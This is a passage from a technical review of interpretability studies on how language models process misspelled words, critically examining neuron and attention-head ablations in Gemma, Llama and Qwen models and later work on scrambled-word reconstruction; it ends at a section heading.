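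A neuron that averages 0.1 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on text with typos has a Δ of only 0.1, because nearly all of its increase over clean text comes from the extra token. A neuron with averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 has a Δ of 0.6. Most neurons in the ten models scored near zero and a few scored much higher. Tsuji and colleagues call the top 0.5 per cent "typo neurons".

The score misses neurons that become less active on misspelled text, even though a drop in activity can be as informative as a rise. It may also leave out part of what a neuron does. Hiraoka and Inui define a neuron as the output of the activation function, and Tsuji and colleagues cite the same definition. In the gated MLP described earlier, where a = σ(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), this would mean σ(W₁x) alone. Setting σ(W₁x) to zero removes the whole neuron, because the product is then zero. But a score based on σ(W₁x) ignores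 W₂x, which helps determine how much the neuron adds to the residual stream and with what sign.

### Zeroing the top 0.5 per cent

For the ablation, Tsuji and colleagues identified the typo neurons from 100 randomly chosen definitions, set those neurons' outputs to zero, and tested the model on the remaining definitions (4,900 for Gemma). As a control, they zeroed a random 0.5 per cent of neurons instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent for definitions with no typo and with one. Before ablation, every model's accuracy on clean text is 100 per cent.

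| Model | Clean, random neurons zeroed | Clean, typo neurons zeroed | Typo, no ablation | Typo, random neurons zeroed | Typo, typo neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99 | 93 | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91 | 73 | 69 | 61 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 87 | 90 | 89 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 | 83 | 94 | 93 | 80 |
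| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99 | 84 | 92 | 91 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98 | 86 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99 | 93 | 96 | 96 | 85 |

The November 2025 conference version has the same figures as the preprint that Tsuji and colleagues posted that February. Both versions label the Qwen 14B rows as results for attention heads. This is presumably a mistake, since the paper's separate results for heads are quite different for that model.

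Tsuji and colleagues expected the ablation to markedly lower accuracy on misspelled text and leave accuracy on clean text unchanged. Accuracy on misspelled text did fall markedly in most models, but accuracy on clean text also fell, by 4 to 27 points. In every model, this drop on clean text was larger than the drop when they zeroed random neurons.

The next table gives the falls in accuracy in points, calculated from the accuracies above. The typo-specific effect is the fall on misspelled text minus the fall on clean text. The excess is the fall on misspelled text minus the fall on the same text when random neurons are zeroed. The last column is the typo-specific effect minus the same effect for random neurons.

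| Model | Fall on clean text | Fall on misspelled text | Typo-specific effect | Excess over random, misspelled text | Typo-specific effect minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 13 | −3 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 3 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 | 23 | −4 | 15 | −3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 11 | −2 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 14 | −3 | 13 | −3 |
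| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16 | 21 | +5 | 20 | +5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 | 12 | −2 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8 | 13 | +5 | 12 | +5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7 | 11 | +4 | 11 | +5 |

In seven of the ten models, accuracy fell at least as much on clean text as on misspelled text. The exceptions are three of the four Qwen models, even after subtracting the control. For Gemma and Qwen, the choice of questions gives the last column a standard error of at most about one point, if the four accuracies used to calculate it are independent, and rounding can shift it by up to two more points. For Llama, with about 900 test questions, the standard error is two to three points. So a value of 5 in a Qwen model probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of neurons, while the values of −3 in Llama could easily be due to chance.

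That calculation assumes a second run would give about the same result, but one entry in the first table casts doubt on this. Zeroing random neurons in Gemma 9B raised its accuracy on misspelled text from 93 to 96 per cent. With 4,900 questions, the choice of questions can hardly explain a rise of that size. Either the model did better without those neurons, or something else differed between the runs, such as where the typos fell. Tsuji and colleagues ran every experiment once, so the variation between runs is unknown and may be as large as the 3 points the same model lost when they zeroed its typo neurons.

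They also write that zeroing random neurons did not reduce accuracy on misspelled text in the Llama and Qwen models. This is correct to within a point for most of these models. But Llama 1B lost 8 points, about a third of the 23 it lost from zeroing its typo neurons. Zeroing any 0.5 per cent of its neurons seems to harm this model, so the 23-point fall overstates the role of the typo neurons.

Comparing falls in accuracy on clean and misspelled text is further complicated because a model has fewer correct answers to lose when the text contains typos. Llama 1B lost 27 per cent of its correct answers on clean text and 33 per cent on misspelled text, so its typo-specific effect becomes positive when measured as a share of correct answers lost. Gemma 27B also changes sign, but only by a fraction of a point. The other eight models keep the same sign.

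### Why clean text suffers too

Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the typo neurons also process grammar or the forms of words in general. This is plausible, since a neuron that helps to identify "young" from "youneg" might well help when the word is spelled correctly. But the method could produce the same result even if the neurons had no second role, because the score measures a difference in activity while the ablation removes all of the neuron's activity.

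Two neurons can have the same Δ of 0.5 when one averages 0.1 on clean text and 0.6 on misspelled text, and the other averages 3.0 and 3.5. Setting the first to zero changes little on clean text, but setting the second to zero removes a large contribution that the rest of the model normally receives, which hurts performance on both clean and misspelled text. If many of the typo neurons are of the second kind, ablating them will hurt performance on all text, and it will be hard to tell what the extra 0.5 does. Ablating random neurons as a control does not correct for this, because most of them are probably less active to begin with.

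A better test, which Tsuji and colleagues did not try, would set each typo neuron to its average activation on clean text. This would barely change how the model processes clean text and would remove only the activity that typos add.

Hiraoka and Inui used the same kind of score to find repetition neurons and also set them to zero, but the effect was more specific. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25 per cent, while the models' general ability to predict text, measured by perplexity, hardly suffered. So zeroing neurons doesn't always cause general damage. However, Hiraoka and Inui zeroed them only from the point where a text began to repeat, whereas Tsuji and colleagues describe no such restriction.

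How researchers select neurons may also matter. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by their activity. They tested six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Zeroing the neurons found for one task harmed performance on that task far more than zeroing the neurons found for another. This comparison is a stricter test of specialisation than one with random neurons, because neurons that matter for every task would pass the random control but fail this one. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

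An equivalent for typos would be to select neurons by the same score for another change to the text, such as the unusual splits, and then compare the damage. Specificity is harder to find here than in Li and Subramani's experiments, because clean and misspelled definitions are two versions of one task, and any neuron needed to name words will matter for both.

The positive results in Qwen could also arise without specialised neurons. Typos probably narrow the right answer's lead, even when the model still chooses it. A disturbance of a given strength would then change more answers on misspelled text than on clean text, whichever neurons caused it. Zeroing random neurons produced no such difference in Qwen, but it disturbed the model much less. To rule this explanation out, the control would need to disturb the residual stream as strongly as removing the typo neurons does, as Kousar and Zia's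 shuffled disturbances did in image models.

### Early layers in Gemma, late layers in Llama and Qwen

The distribution of typo neurons across layers differs between model families. Gemma 2 models have many in the first fifth of their layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models have many in the last fifth. All ten models also have many in the middle layers. Size seems to matter less than family, as models within each family show broadly the same pattern.

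Tsuji and colleagues interpret these positions using the stages proposed by Lad and colleagues. On their reading, Gemma repairs typos in its early layers, while it merges tokens into words. Llama and Qwen repair them in their late layers, where the model removes noise and, according to an earlier proposal, turns words back into tokens. Both repairs would rely on local context, which Tsuji and colleagues define as the other pieces of the same word. The middle layers would use global context, the rest of the prompt. They conclude that models can repair typos with active typo neurons in either the early or the late layers, and that middle-layer neurons are central to repair from global context.

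The evidence for this is indirect because Tsuji and colleagues did not zero the early, middle and late typo neurons separately or vary how much context the model could see. The finding about middle layers is also weaker than it sounds, because they define the middle as 20 to 80 per cent of the model's depth, which would contain about 60 per cent of the typo neurons if these were spread evenly over the layers.

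The late peak may partly result from how the score is calculated. Δ measures a neuron's raw change in activation, without adjusting for how much its activation normally varies. If activations are larger in the last layers, neurons there will rank higher for any property. Hiraoka and Inui's results give some reason to suspect this, since they found more repetition neurons in the last layer than in any other in all four models they studied, including Llama 3.2 3B. Dividing each Δ by the neuron's usual spread would show whether the late typo neurons are really more sensitive to typos. Larger activations in the last layers would not explain why Gemma's typo neurons are early.

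### With 16 typos

Tsuji and colleagues repeated the search with typos in 16 words of the prompt, far more than a real text would contain. The highest Δ rose in all ten models, while the average over all neurons stayed close to zero. The extra typos therefore made some neurons much more active but had little effect on most.

In Llama and Qwen, the typo neurons were now mostly in the late layers. But a 0.5 per cent cut-off always selects the same number of neurons, so strong responses in late layers can exclude other neurons that are as active as before. Tsuji and colleagues therefore also counted every neuron whose Δ exceeded the lowest Δ among the typo neurons found with a single typo. By this count, typo neurons increased in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, they decreased in the early layers and increased in the late ones.

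The total number of typo neurons rose a great deal in most of the models, but not in Gemma 27B or Qwen 32B. Tsuji and colleagues infer that typo neurons in larger models can fix typos regardless of how many there are. This inference is weak for two reasons. First, they did not ablate any neurons in prompts with 16 typos, so it is unknown whether the neurons were fixing anything. Second, Gemma 27B and Qwen 32B are also the two models they ran at lower numerical precision. Rounding may have little effect on averages like these, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of precision from that of size.

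The threshold itself may not carry over from one typo to 16 either. The position before the answer makes up a large part of Mₓ when there is one typo (a third in the example), but with 16 misspelled words it is one of 30 or more positions, so Δ measures almost entirely what happens at the misspelled words. A neuron that responds to typos only when the model is about to answer would therefore fall in the ranking even if its behaviour had not changed.

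To test whether the same neurons respond to one typo and to 16, Tsuji and colleagues used normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engines. They ranked the neurons by their Δ with one typo, then added up the neurons' scores with 16 typos, giving the top ranks more weight. They divided this sum by the total for the best possible ranking, so a value of 1 means the order is ideal.

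| Family | NDCG, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.944, 0.916, 0.905 |
| Llama 3 | 0.948, 0.910, 0.957 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.939, 0.937, 0.931, 0.877 |

The values are high, so largely the same neurons respond to one typo and to many. In Gemma and Qwen the agreement becomes slightly weaker with size, and the lowest value again belongs to a model run at lower precision. (The description of the method gives the cut-off as 5 per cent of neurons and calls this consistent with the other experiments, which used 0.5 per cent. One of the two figures may be a misprint.)

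Each score is an average over many texts, so high agreement between one and 16 typos doesn't mean that the same neurons respond to every typo. In Li and Subramani's tasks, the neurons that mattered in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 per cent of those that mattered in a typical example. If the same is true of typos, the top 0.5 per cent by average score contains few of the neurons that help with any particular typo, and zeroing that group would understate how much the model depends on such neurons.

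### Repaired and damaged answers

A neuron may be more active on misspelled text because it helps to repair the word, or because the typo has disturbed it, in which case the model might do better without it. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot distinguish these two causes. Lee and Lee found that Korean typos shift a model's internal state whether or not its answer is right, which is a similar reason for caution.

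In the three Gemma models, Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions for which the model still gave the right word despite a typo with 100 for which the typo led to a wrong word. They identified the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each group and compared how these were distributed over the layers.

In all three models, the successes had more typo neurons than the failures between 20 and 40 per cent of the model's depth. The failures had more in the early layers of the 9B and 27B models and around the middle of the 2B model. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that neurons between 20 and 40 per cent of the depth are important for repair, and that the 2B model's strong responses around the middle are mostly signs of damage.

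The result for the two larger models is hard to reconcile with their account of Gemma, in which the early layers repair typos while merging tokens into words. If early typo neurons are more common when repair fails, some of them may be reacting to the failure or contributing to it. Tsuji and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that some early neurons have other roles and interfere with recognising the typo. The early peak in Gemma is therefore poor evidence for early repair.

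The two groups of definitions may also differ in more than the outcome. A typo in a long, rare name such as "Palaemonidae" is harder to recover from than one in "young", and it probably also activates different neurons. If such names are more common among the failures, that alone would make the layers differ. Testing different typos in the same definition, some that the model recovers from and some that it doesn't, would remove this problem.

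Replacing the typo neurons' activity with its average on clean text, as suggested above, could settle more directly whether these neurons repair typos or are merely disturbed by them. The replacement should lower accuracy on misspelled text if the neurons repair typos, and raise it if they are only disturbed, because it undoes the disturbance. Zeroing the neurons can't distinguish the two when it also harms accuracy on clean text.

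### Whether larger models depend less on typo neurons

Tsuji and colleagues report that, without its typo neurons, the smallest model of each family lost 13 to 23 points on misspelled text, and the largest lost 4 to 14. This may mean that larger models rely less on typo neurons, but the paper draws a conclusion about size only from its results on attention heads, not from the neuron ablation.

The losses do not shrink steadily as models grow. Gemma 27B lost slightly more than Gemma 9B, Llama 8B more than Llama 3B, and Qwen 14B slightly more than Qwen 7B. After subtracting the loss for random neurons, Gemma's losses do shrink steadily, from 14 to 6 to 3 points. This is the clearest trend with size in the data, although half of the 9B model's 6 points come from the odd rise in its random control. On the same measure, Qwen's losses shrink from 20 to 12 points and then barely change between 7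 and 32 billion parameters, while Llama's shrink from 15 to 10 and then grow to 13.

Gemma's decline is more striking because Tsuji and colleagues zeroed a fixed 0.5 per cent of neurons, which meant zeroing more of them in larger models. The layer counts and widths in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) imply about 240,000 neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model and about 1.7 million in the largest. (The published widths count both halves of the gated layer, so each layer has half as many neurons as its published width.) The share zeroed was thus about 1,200 neurons in the 2B model, 3,000 in the 9B model and 8,500 in the 27B model. The largest model had seven times as many neurons zeroed as the smallest, but lost less than a third as many points.

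Qwen 32B has about 1.8 million neurons, according to the dimensions in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), so the ablation removed about 8,800 of them. This is close to the number removed from Gemma 27B, and the two models had similar accuracy on misspelled text before ablation (96 and 95 per cent). Yet Qwen 32B lost 11 points and Gemma 27B lost 4. This gap between families at a similar size is larger than the gap between Llama 3B and 8B or between Qwen 7B and 32B.

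A smaller fall could also mean that the larger model has more typo neurons than the top 0.5 per cent includes, so that plenty remain, or that later layers make up for the loss. A single cut-off cannot show whether Gemma 27B would go on losing little or collapse once the next few thousand neurons were zeroed. Hiraoka and Inui, studying repetition neurons, plotted the effect of zeroing different numbers of them, with a random control for each number.

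Not all measures of the damage decline with model size. One alternative is the factor by which the ablation reduces the odds of a correct answer on misspelled text, which accounts for larger models starting closer to 100 per cent accuracy.

| Family | Points lost on misspelled text | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 13, 3, 4 | 2.3, 1.5, 1.9 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 23, 11, 14 | 2.6, 2.4, 3.9 |
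| Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 21, 12, 13, 11 | 4.7, 2.9, 4.2, 4.2 |

By this measure, typos harm Llama 8B more than any other model in its family, and they harm Qwen 32B nearly as much as Qwen 3B. Gemma 27B still does somewhat better than Gemma 2B, but that difference could be due to rounding, since the published accuracies are given in whole per cents. Rounding could not change Llama 8B's place as the worst in its family.

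The choice of questions probably also favours the larger models, because they answer with wider margins. Sharing definitions within a family makes the questions differ less between models, but a larger model would probably still answer the shared questions more confidently. Tsuji and colleagues do not report the change in logits, which would measure the damage more directly.

Models within a family also differ in more than size. Google reports in *Gemma explained* that it trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, here the 27B model. The 27B model was not distilled, so the training method changes between 9 and 27 billion parameters in the family with the clearest trend. The Llama models come from two releases, 3.2 for the two smaller ones and 3.1 for the 8B model. Qwen 2.5 is a single release, though its largest model ran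 at lower precision.

Whether larger models have less specialised typo neurons is a separate question from how much damage the ablation does. The last column of the second table shows no decline in specialisation with size: the values are 0, 0 and 1 in Gemma; −3, 0 and −3 in Llama; and 5, 0, 5 and 5 in Qwen. Between Qwen 3B and Qwen 32B, the damage fell from 21 to 11 points on misspelled text and from 16 to 7 on clean text. The larger model therefore depended less on these neurons in general, but about as much as before on whatever they contribute to handling typos. These results come from one task and one kind of typo, insertions, which leave every original letter in place. A model that has to recover a missing or replaced letter might depend on other neurons.

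## Attention heads that respond to typos, and a control that failed

Tsuji and colleagues draw only one conclusion about model size from switching off parts of the models, and it concerns attention heads. In the same ten models, they scored every head by how its attention changed on misspelled text, switched off the 1.5 per cent that changed most (the typo heads), and compared the damage with that caused by switching off random heads. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off typo heads. In five of the other models, switching off either set left the model almost unable to do the task. The February 2025 preprint and the November 2025 conference version explain the Gemma result differently, and the experiment is too weak to support either explanation.

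### Scoring a head by how widely it attends

At each token position, a head divides its attention between that token and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution P over m tokens. Tsuji and colleagues measure how far P is from the uniform distribution Uₘ, which gives every token a weight of 1/m. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, divided by its largest possible value:

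c = D(P ‖ Uₘ) / log₂ m = 1 − H(P) / log₂ m

H(P) is the entropy of the weights, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The result is 0 if the head attends equally to all tokens and 1 if it attends to only one. With four tokens, weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 0.5, while weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.32. Without the division by log₂ m, texts with typos would tend to score higher because they have more tokens.

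For a head h and a dataset X, s(h, X) adds up c over all positions in a text and averages the totals over the texts. As with neurons, the score compares the three versions of each definition:

Δ(h) = s(h, typo) − max( s(h, clean), s(h, split) )

A positive Δ means the head concentrates on fewer tokens when the text has a typo, and a negative Δ means it spreads its attention more widely. The typo heads are those with the largest Δ in either direction.

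In all ten models, the most negative score was about ten times as far from zero as the most positive one. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that heads fix typos by using the wider context rather than by focusing on specific tokens. With 16 typos instead of one, the average score was about seven or eight times as far below zero, and largely the same heads responded.

But a head with a negative score may still focus on the typo. Most of the typo heads that Tsuji and colleagues inspected in Gemma 9B attend strongly to the marker that opens every text, and this attention may carry little information. Suppose such a head gives the marker 95 per cent of its attention on clean text, but on misspelled text gives 60 per cent to the marker and 35 per cent to "you", the first piece of "youneg". Its score is negative because its attention is more spread out on the misspelled text, even though it has started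 to attend to the misspelled word.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that misspelled words attract attention. They measured the share of attention going to the tokens of misspelled words in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they swapped two letters in 30 per cent of the words, this share was 17 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 30 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 53 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B. It was often larger than those tokens' share of the prompt.

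Some of this extra attention seems to help. On 100 mathematics questions per model, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model's attention pattern with the one from the correctly spelled question, but left the misspelled tokens in place. Accuracy fell further in all four models, and in three of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. However, using an attention pattern computed for different tokens may itself lower accuracy.

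The formula for Δ has another weakness when scores are negative. A head that averages 0.60 per position on clean text and 0.50 on both split and misspelled text would get −0.10, even though it responds to the unusual tokens and not to the misspelling. Taking the larger of the two baselines is strict for positive scores but lenient for negative ones. (The printed formula adds up positions instead of averaging them. If the published scores do the same, the clean text will rarely have the larger total, because it is shorter, and the problem mostly disappears.)

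Tsuji and colleagues also report that more heads score near zero as models grow, but they show this with heat maps rather than counts. The average score moves towards zero only in Gemma, from −0.0045 in the smallest model to −0.0032 in the largest. In Llama and Qwen, the largest model's average is further from zero than the smallest's. The share of responsive heads could shrink without their number falling, because the largest Gemma model has about seven times as many heads as the smallest.

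### Removing 1.5 per cent of the heads

Tsuji and colleagues tested the ablation on the same word-naming task they had used for neurons. They set all the attention weights of the chosen heads to zero, so these heads passed nothing on. In Gemma, this removed 3 heads from the 2B model, 10 from the 9B and 22 from the 27B. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which is again 100 on clean text without ablation.

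| Model | Clean, random heads zeroed | Clean, typo heads zeroed | Typo, no ablation | Typo, random heads zeroed | Typo, typo heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87 | 81 | 86 | 80 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80 | 89 | 93 | 76 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 69 | 95 | 33 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 0 | 69 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 18 | 90 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 10 | 94 | 8 | 9 |
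| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97 | 46 | 92 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 | 39 | 92 | 53 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9 | 13 | 95 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18 | 15 | 96 | 16 | 15 |

The smallest Gemma model is the only one in which removing the typo heads does more harm than removing random heads. In the 27B model, removing random heads lowers the score on misspelled text by 62 points, compared with 28 for the typo heads.

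The Llama models can barely do the task after either ablation. Without ten randomly chosen heads out of its 672, Llama 3B gave answers such as "bridge" followed by many repetitions of "and", or a single letter. Gemma 9B's mistakes after losing random heads were still ordinary ones, such as answering "install" instead of "reinstall".

In Qwen, removing the typo heads does much more harm than removing random heads at 3 billion parameters, where accuracy on misspelled text is 41 per cent without the typo heads and 88 per cent without the random ones. It does somewhat more harm at 7 billion (37 against 53 per cent). At 14 and 32 billion, both ablations leave accuracy at 9 to 16 per cent, and the small differences between them don't clearly show which heads matter more. Tsuji and colleagues take the results at 3 and 7 billion as a sign that typo heads remain important in mid-sized Qwen models.

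Those heads are not specific to typos, though. In Qwen 3B, removing them lowered the score by 51 points on misspelled text and 54 on clean text. The drop was larger on clean text in nine of the ten models, and in Gemma 9B it was one point smaller. This comparison means little for the models that collapsed, because they gave few correct answers on either kind of text once the heads were removed.

### Two explanations for the same numbers

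The preprint by Tsuji and colleagues concludes from the Gemma results that typo heads matter less in larger models. Its explanation is that the 2B model has few heads and has to use them for typos, while in the 9B and 27B models the typo heads contribute less than other heads. The conference version attributes typo correction to a few specific heads in the small model and to many heads in the larger ones, including heads that the task doesn't normally need. Both versions report the same accuracies.

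Removing the typo heads lowered the Gemma models' scores on misspelled text by 11, 12 and 28 points, from the smallest model to the largest, so the damage grew with size. Removing random heads lowered them by 6, 17 and 62 points. The preprint's account depends on this comparison, which is the only reason the typo heads look less important in the larger models.

The conference version has a different problem. If many heads perform the same function and can replace one another, removing 1.5 per cent of them should do little harm. A fall to 33 per cent suggests that the model needs some of the removed heads, or that particular combination of them. The fall also has little to do with typos, since removing the same random heads lowered the 27B model's score on clean text by 65 points.

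A simpler explanation is that the random draw included essential heads. Suppose one head in 20 is essential in every Gemma model. A random draw of 3 heads then has a 14 per cent chance of including at least one of them, rising to 40 per cent for a draw of 10 and 68 per cent for a draw of 22. Random ablation would therefore tend to do more damage in larger models even if they were organised in the same way as smaller ones. A method that selects heads for their response to typos might happen to avoid the essential ones.

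In an appendix missing from the preprint, Tsuji and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to have removed particularly important heads from Llama 3B by accident, because broken answers appeared often even though they drew a new set of ten heads each time. Their conclusion would follow if essential heads were rare, but if one head in five were essential, 89 per cent of draws would include at least one.

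They suggest that these models need most of their heads to work at the same time because the developers trained them without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. But they point out that the models that coped better with the ablation were also trained without dropout, so this can't explain the difference. They also acknowledge that their head ablation did not always work well outside Gemma.

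The two versions also describe one head differently. When the definition "not refined or processed" contained the typo "pbrocessed", head 11 in layer 2 of Gemma 9B attended to sentence boundaries. The preprint describes this head as damaged by the typo, while the conference version says it might also help to detect typos. Neither the change in attention nor the effect of removing the head along with nine others can show which description is right.

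### How much random draws vary

Other studies have found large differences between random draws of heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a random control in Pythia 1B that raised a score from 4 to 36 per cent. Eight further draws, with the same number of heads from each layer, gave scores between 0.65 and 28.3 per cent, with an average of 8. The unusual result persisted when the experimenters left the suspected heads out of the ablation, so it did not come from one identifiable head. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, all draws fell within about one point of each other, so a random control that is stable in one model may not be stable in another.

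*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) describes a test on school mathematics in which removing one random early-layer head from a 7-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy by 45.4 points. Removing either of two other random heads changed accuracy by less than 2 points. The paper draws no conclusion from this test and recommends comparing a head with 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers. It also recommends checking whether the model still answers in the right format, which would help distinguish a failure to understand typos from the kind of collapse seen in Llama.

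Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared five selected heads with 1,000 random draws from a model's 144 heads, and with a second control drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. The selected heads had clearly larger effects than either control on data not used to select them. Applying this method to Gemma 27B would show whether a fall of 62 points is typical of 22 random heads or the result of an unlucky draw.

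Drawing more random heads would not make the comparison fair if they differed from typo heads in general importance. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which studies a model of images and text, takes control heads from the same layers as the selected heads, and in one version also matches them on how much they attend to the image. For typos, the experimenter could remove each head alone, measure the damage on clean text, and choose control heads whose removal does similar damage. If removing the typo heads then did more damage on misspelled text than removing the controls, that would be better evidence that the typo heads help handle typos.

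The test questions matter too. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used only problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 10 to 90 per cent of the time, so accuracy could rise or fall. In Tsuji and colleagues' tests, accuracy started at 100 per cent and ended near zero in five models. For this reason, Huang recommends a continuous measure, such as the change in the correct answer's logit.

Removing one head at a time avoids most of the collapse, but it misses heads that work together or replace each other. Busigin and Pinter copied head outputs between runs of Llama2-7B and found that three heads had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Single-head tests would therefore need follow-up tests on small groups of heads.

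### A single head in Llama 3.2 1B

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a forum post written for an AI safety course, describes ablating single heads in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models that collapsed when Tsuji and colleagues removed heads in groups. Asked what "comptuer" means, the intact model answered that it means a computer. With one head in the first layer set to zero, it answered "to be a part of something". The same ablation had no noticeable effect on text without typos.

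The head is a subword-merging head, which moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) had already found such heads in the lower layers of a language model, where they were among the most important heads for the later pieces of words but unimportant for other tokens.

The post's author then removed each head in turn and measured the model's loss on sentences with typos followed by their corrections. Removing the subword-merging head had the largest effect on the loss, but several others also affected it. One was an induction head, which helps continue patterns from earlier in the text, and removing it affected the loss on clean sentences too.

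The result was clearer in a narrower test, where the prompt contained only a misspelled word, labelled as incorrect, and asked for the correct one. The author swapped the first two letters of each word, kept the words that the model could correct, and measured how much higher the logit was for the right answer than for the misspelling's first token. Of the heads, only the subword-merging head had a substantial effect on this difference. Removing whole MLPs in the first few layers also reduced it, but that harms the model on all tasks.

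It is less certain what the head passes on. For "ewather", which the tokeniser splits into "ew" and "ather", the author converted the head's output at "ather" directly into token predictions. Eight of the top ten began with w, including "Weld", "ward" and "wallet", but "weather" was not among them. In most of the examples, the predictions began with the last letter of the previous token. In "ewather", that letter is also the first letter of the correct word, because of how the author made the typos, so we can't tell from this example whether the head copies a letter or helps to restore the start of the word. Testing typos with deleted or replaced letters would distinguish the two possibilities.

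Tsuji and colleagues' score might also miss this head. They found no strongly responding heads in the first tenth of the layers in any Llama model, and this head is in the first of its model's 16 layers. Because of the split control, a head that joins word pieces regardless of spelling would score near zero. The forum post has no such control, so its result shows that the model needs this head to put broken words back together, but not that the head does anything specific to misspelling.

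Larger models have heads of the same kind. Lad and colleagues identified one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, and the three heads that Busigin and Pinter found in Llama2-7B also carry information between the pieces of a word. Neither study removed these heads and measured the effect on misspelled words, so it is untested whether larger models rely on one head to correct typos as heavily as Llama 3.2 1B seems to.

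## Where small and large models rebuild broken words

Two groups of researchers have measured, layer by layer, how deep in the network a broken word becomes recognisable, which ablations do not show. One group scrambled the letters inside long words and ran the sentences through Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The other kept the spelling correct but fed the text to models one character at a time. Models of every size rebuilt many of the words. In the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger models rebuilt more of the words in their early layers and lost much less accuracy, but some models of similar size from different families differed even more.

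### Following a scrambled word through Llama

People can often read words whose inner letters are out of order, an effect popularly known as typoglycemia. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, studied how language models do this. They took sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and picked words of at least ten letters that the tokeniser keeps as a single token. Of 20,000 samples, 7,556 met their conditions.

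They varied two things, each at five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives 25 combinations:

- The scramble ratio is the share of a word's inner letters that they shuffled. The first and last letters always stay in place. "Relationship" has ten inner letters, and shuffling five of them (a ratio of 0.5) gives "relatinioshp".
- Context integrity is the share of the sentence's other words that they kept. They replaced the rest with underscores.

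At the mildest ratio, a ten-letter word has only two neighbouring letters swapped.

Like other typos, scrambling usually makes the tokeniser split the word. Suppose the pieces of "relatinioshp" are "rel", "atin", "ios" and "hp". A language model reads from left to right, so only at "hp" has it seen the whole word. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the vector at the last piece with the vector of the original word's single token:

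score at layer L = (o · s) / (‖o‖ ‖s‖)

The semantic reconstruction score is the cosine similarity between o, the vector of "relationship" at layer L, and s, the vector of "hp" at the same layer. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

At the input to the first layer, the two vectors are unrelated however mild the scrambling. In the 1B and 3B models the score then rises with depth. Wang and colleagues describe words with a scramble ratio of 0.25 as almost perfectly reconstructed by the last layer, while fully scrambled words reach only about 0.5. (They also put the difference between the two at 30 per cent, so "almost perfectly" may mean 0.7 or 0.8.)

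Removing context changed very little. With a ratio of 0.25, the curves for the five levels of context are nearly the same in all three models, apart from a slight drop when no other words remain. The 3B model's curves are also almost identical for fully scrambled words, where one would expect context to help most.

The score is an imperfect measure of recovered meaning. In the last layers, the vector at a position increasingly represents the model's prediction of what comes next, so two different words that are both likely to precede "with" could have similar vectors. Vectors of unrelated words may also point partly in the same direction, which would make a score of 0.5 weaker evidence that the model has recovered the word's meaning. Scoring the scrambled word against an unrelated word would provide the missing baseline.

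Wang and colleagues checked the score against the models' predictions. For each word, they compared pairs of scrambling levels and counted how often the level with the lower final-layer score also changed the predicted continuation more. When the levels were far apart, this was true of nearly all pairs. But heavier scrambling both lowers the score and changes the predictions more, so any quantity that falls as scrambling increases would pass this check, even a count of the letters still in place. The check also covers only the final layer, so it does not validate the curves through the earlier layers.

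### The late decline in the 70B model

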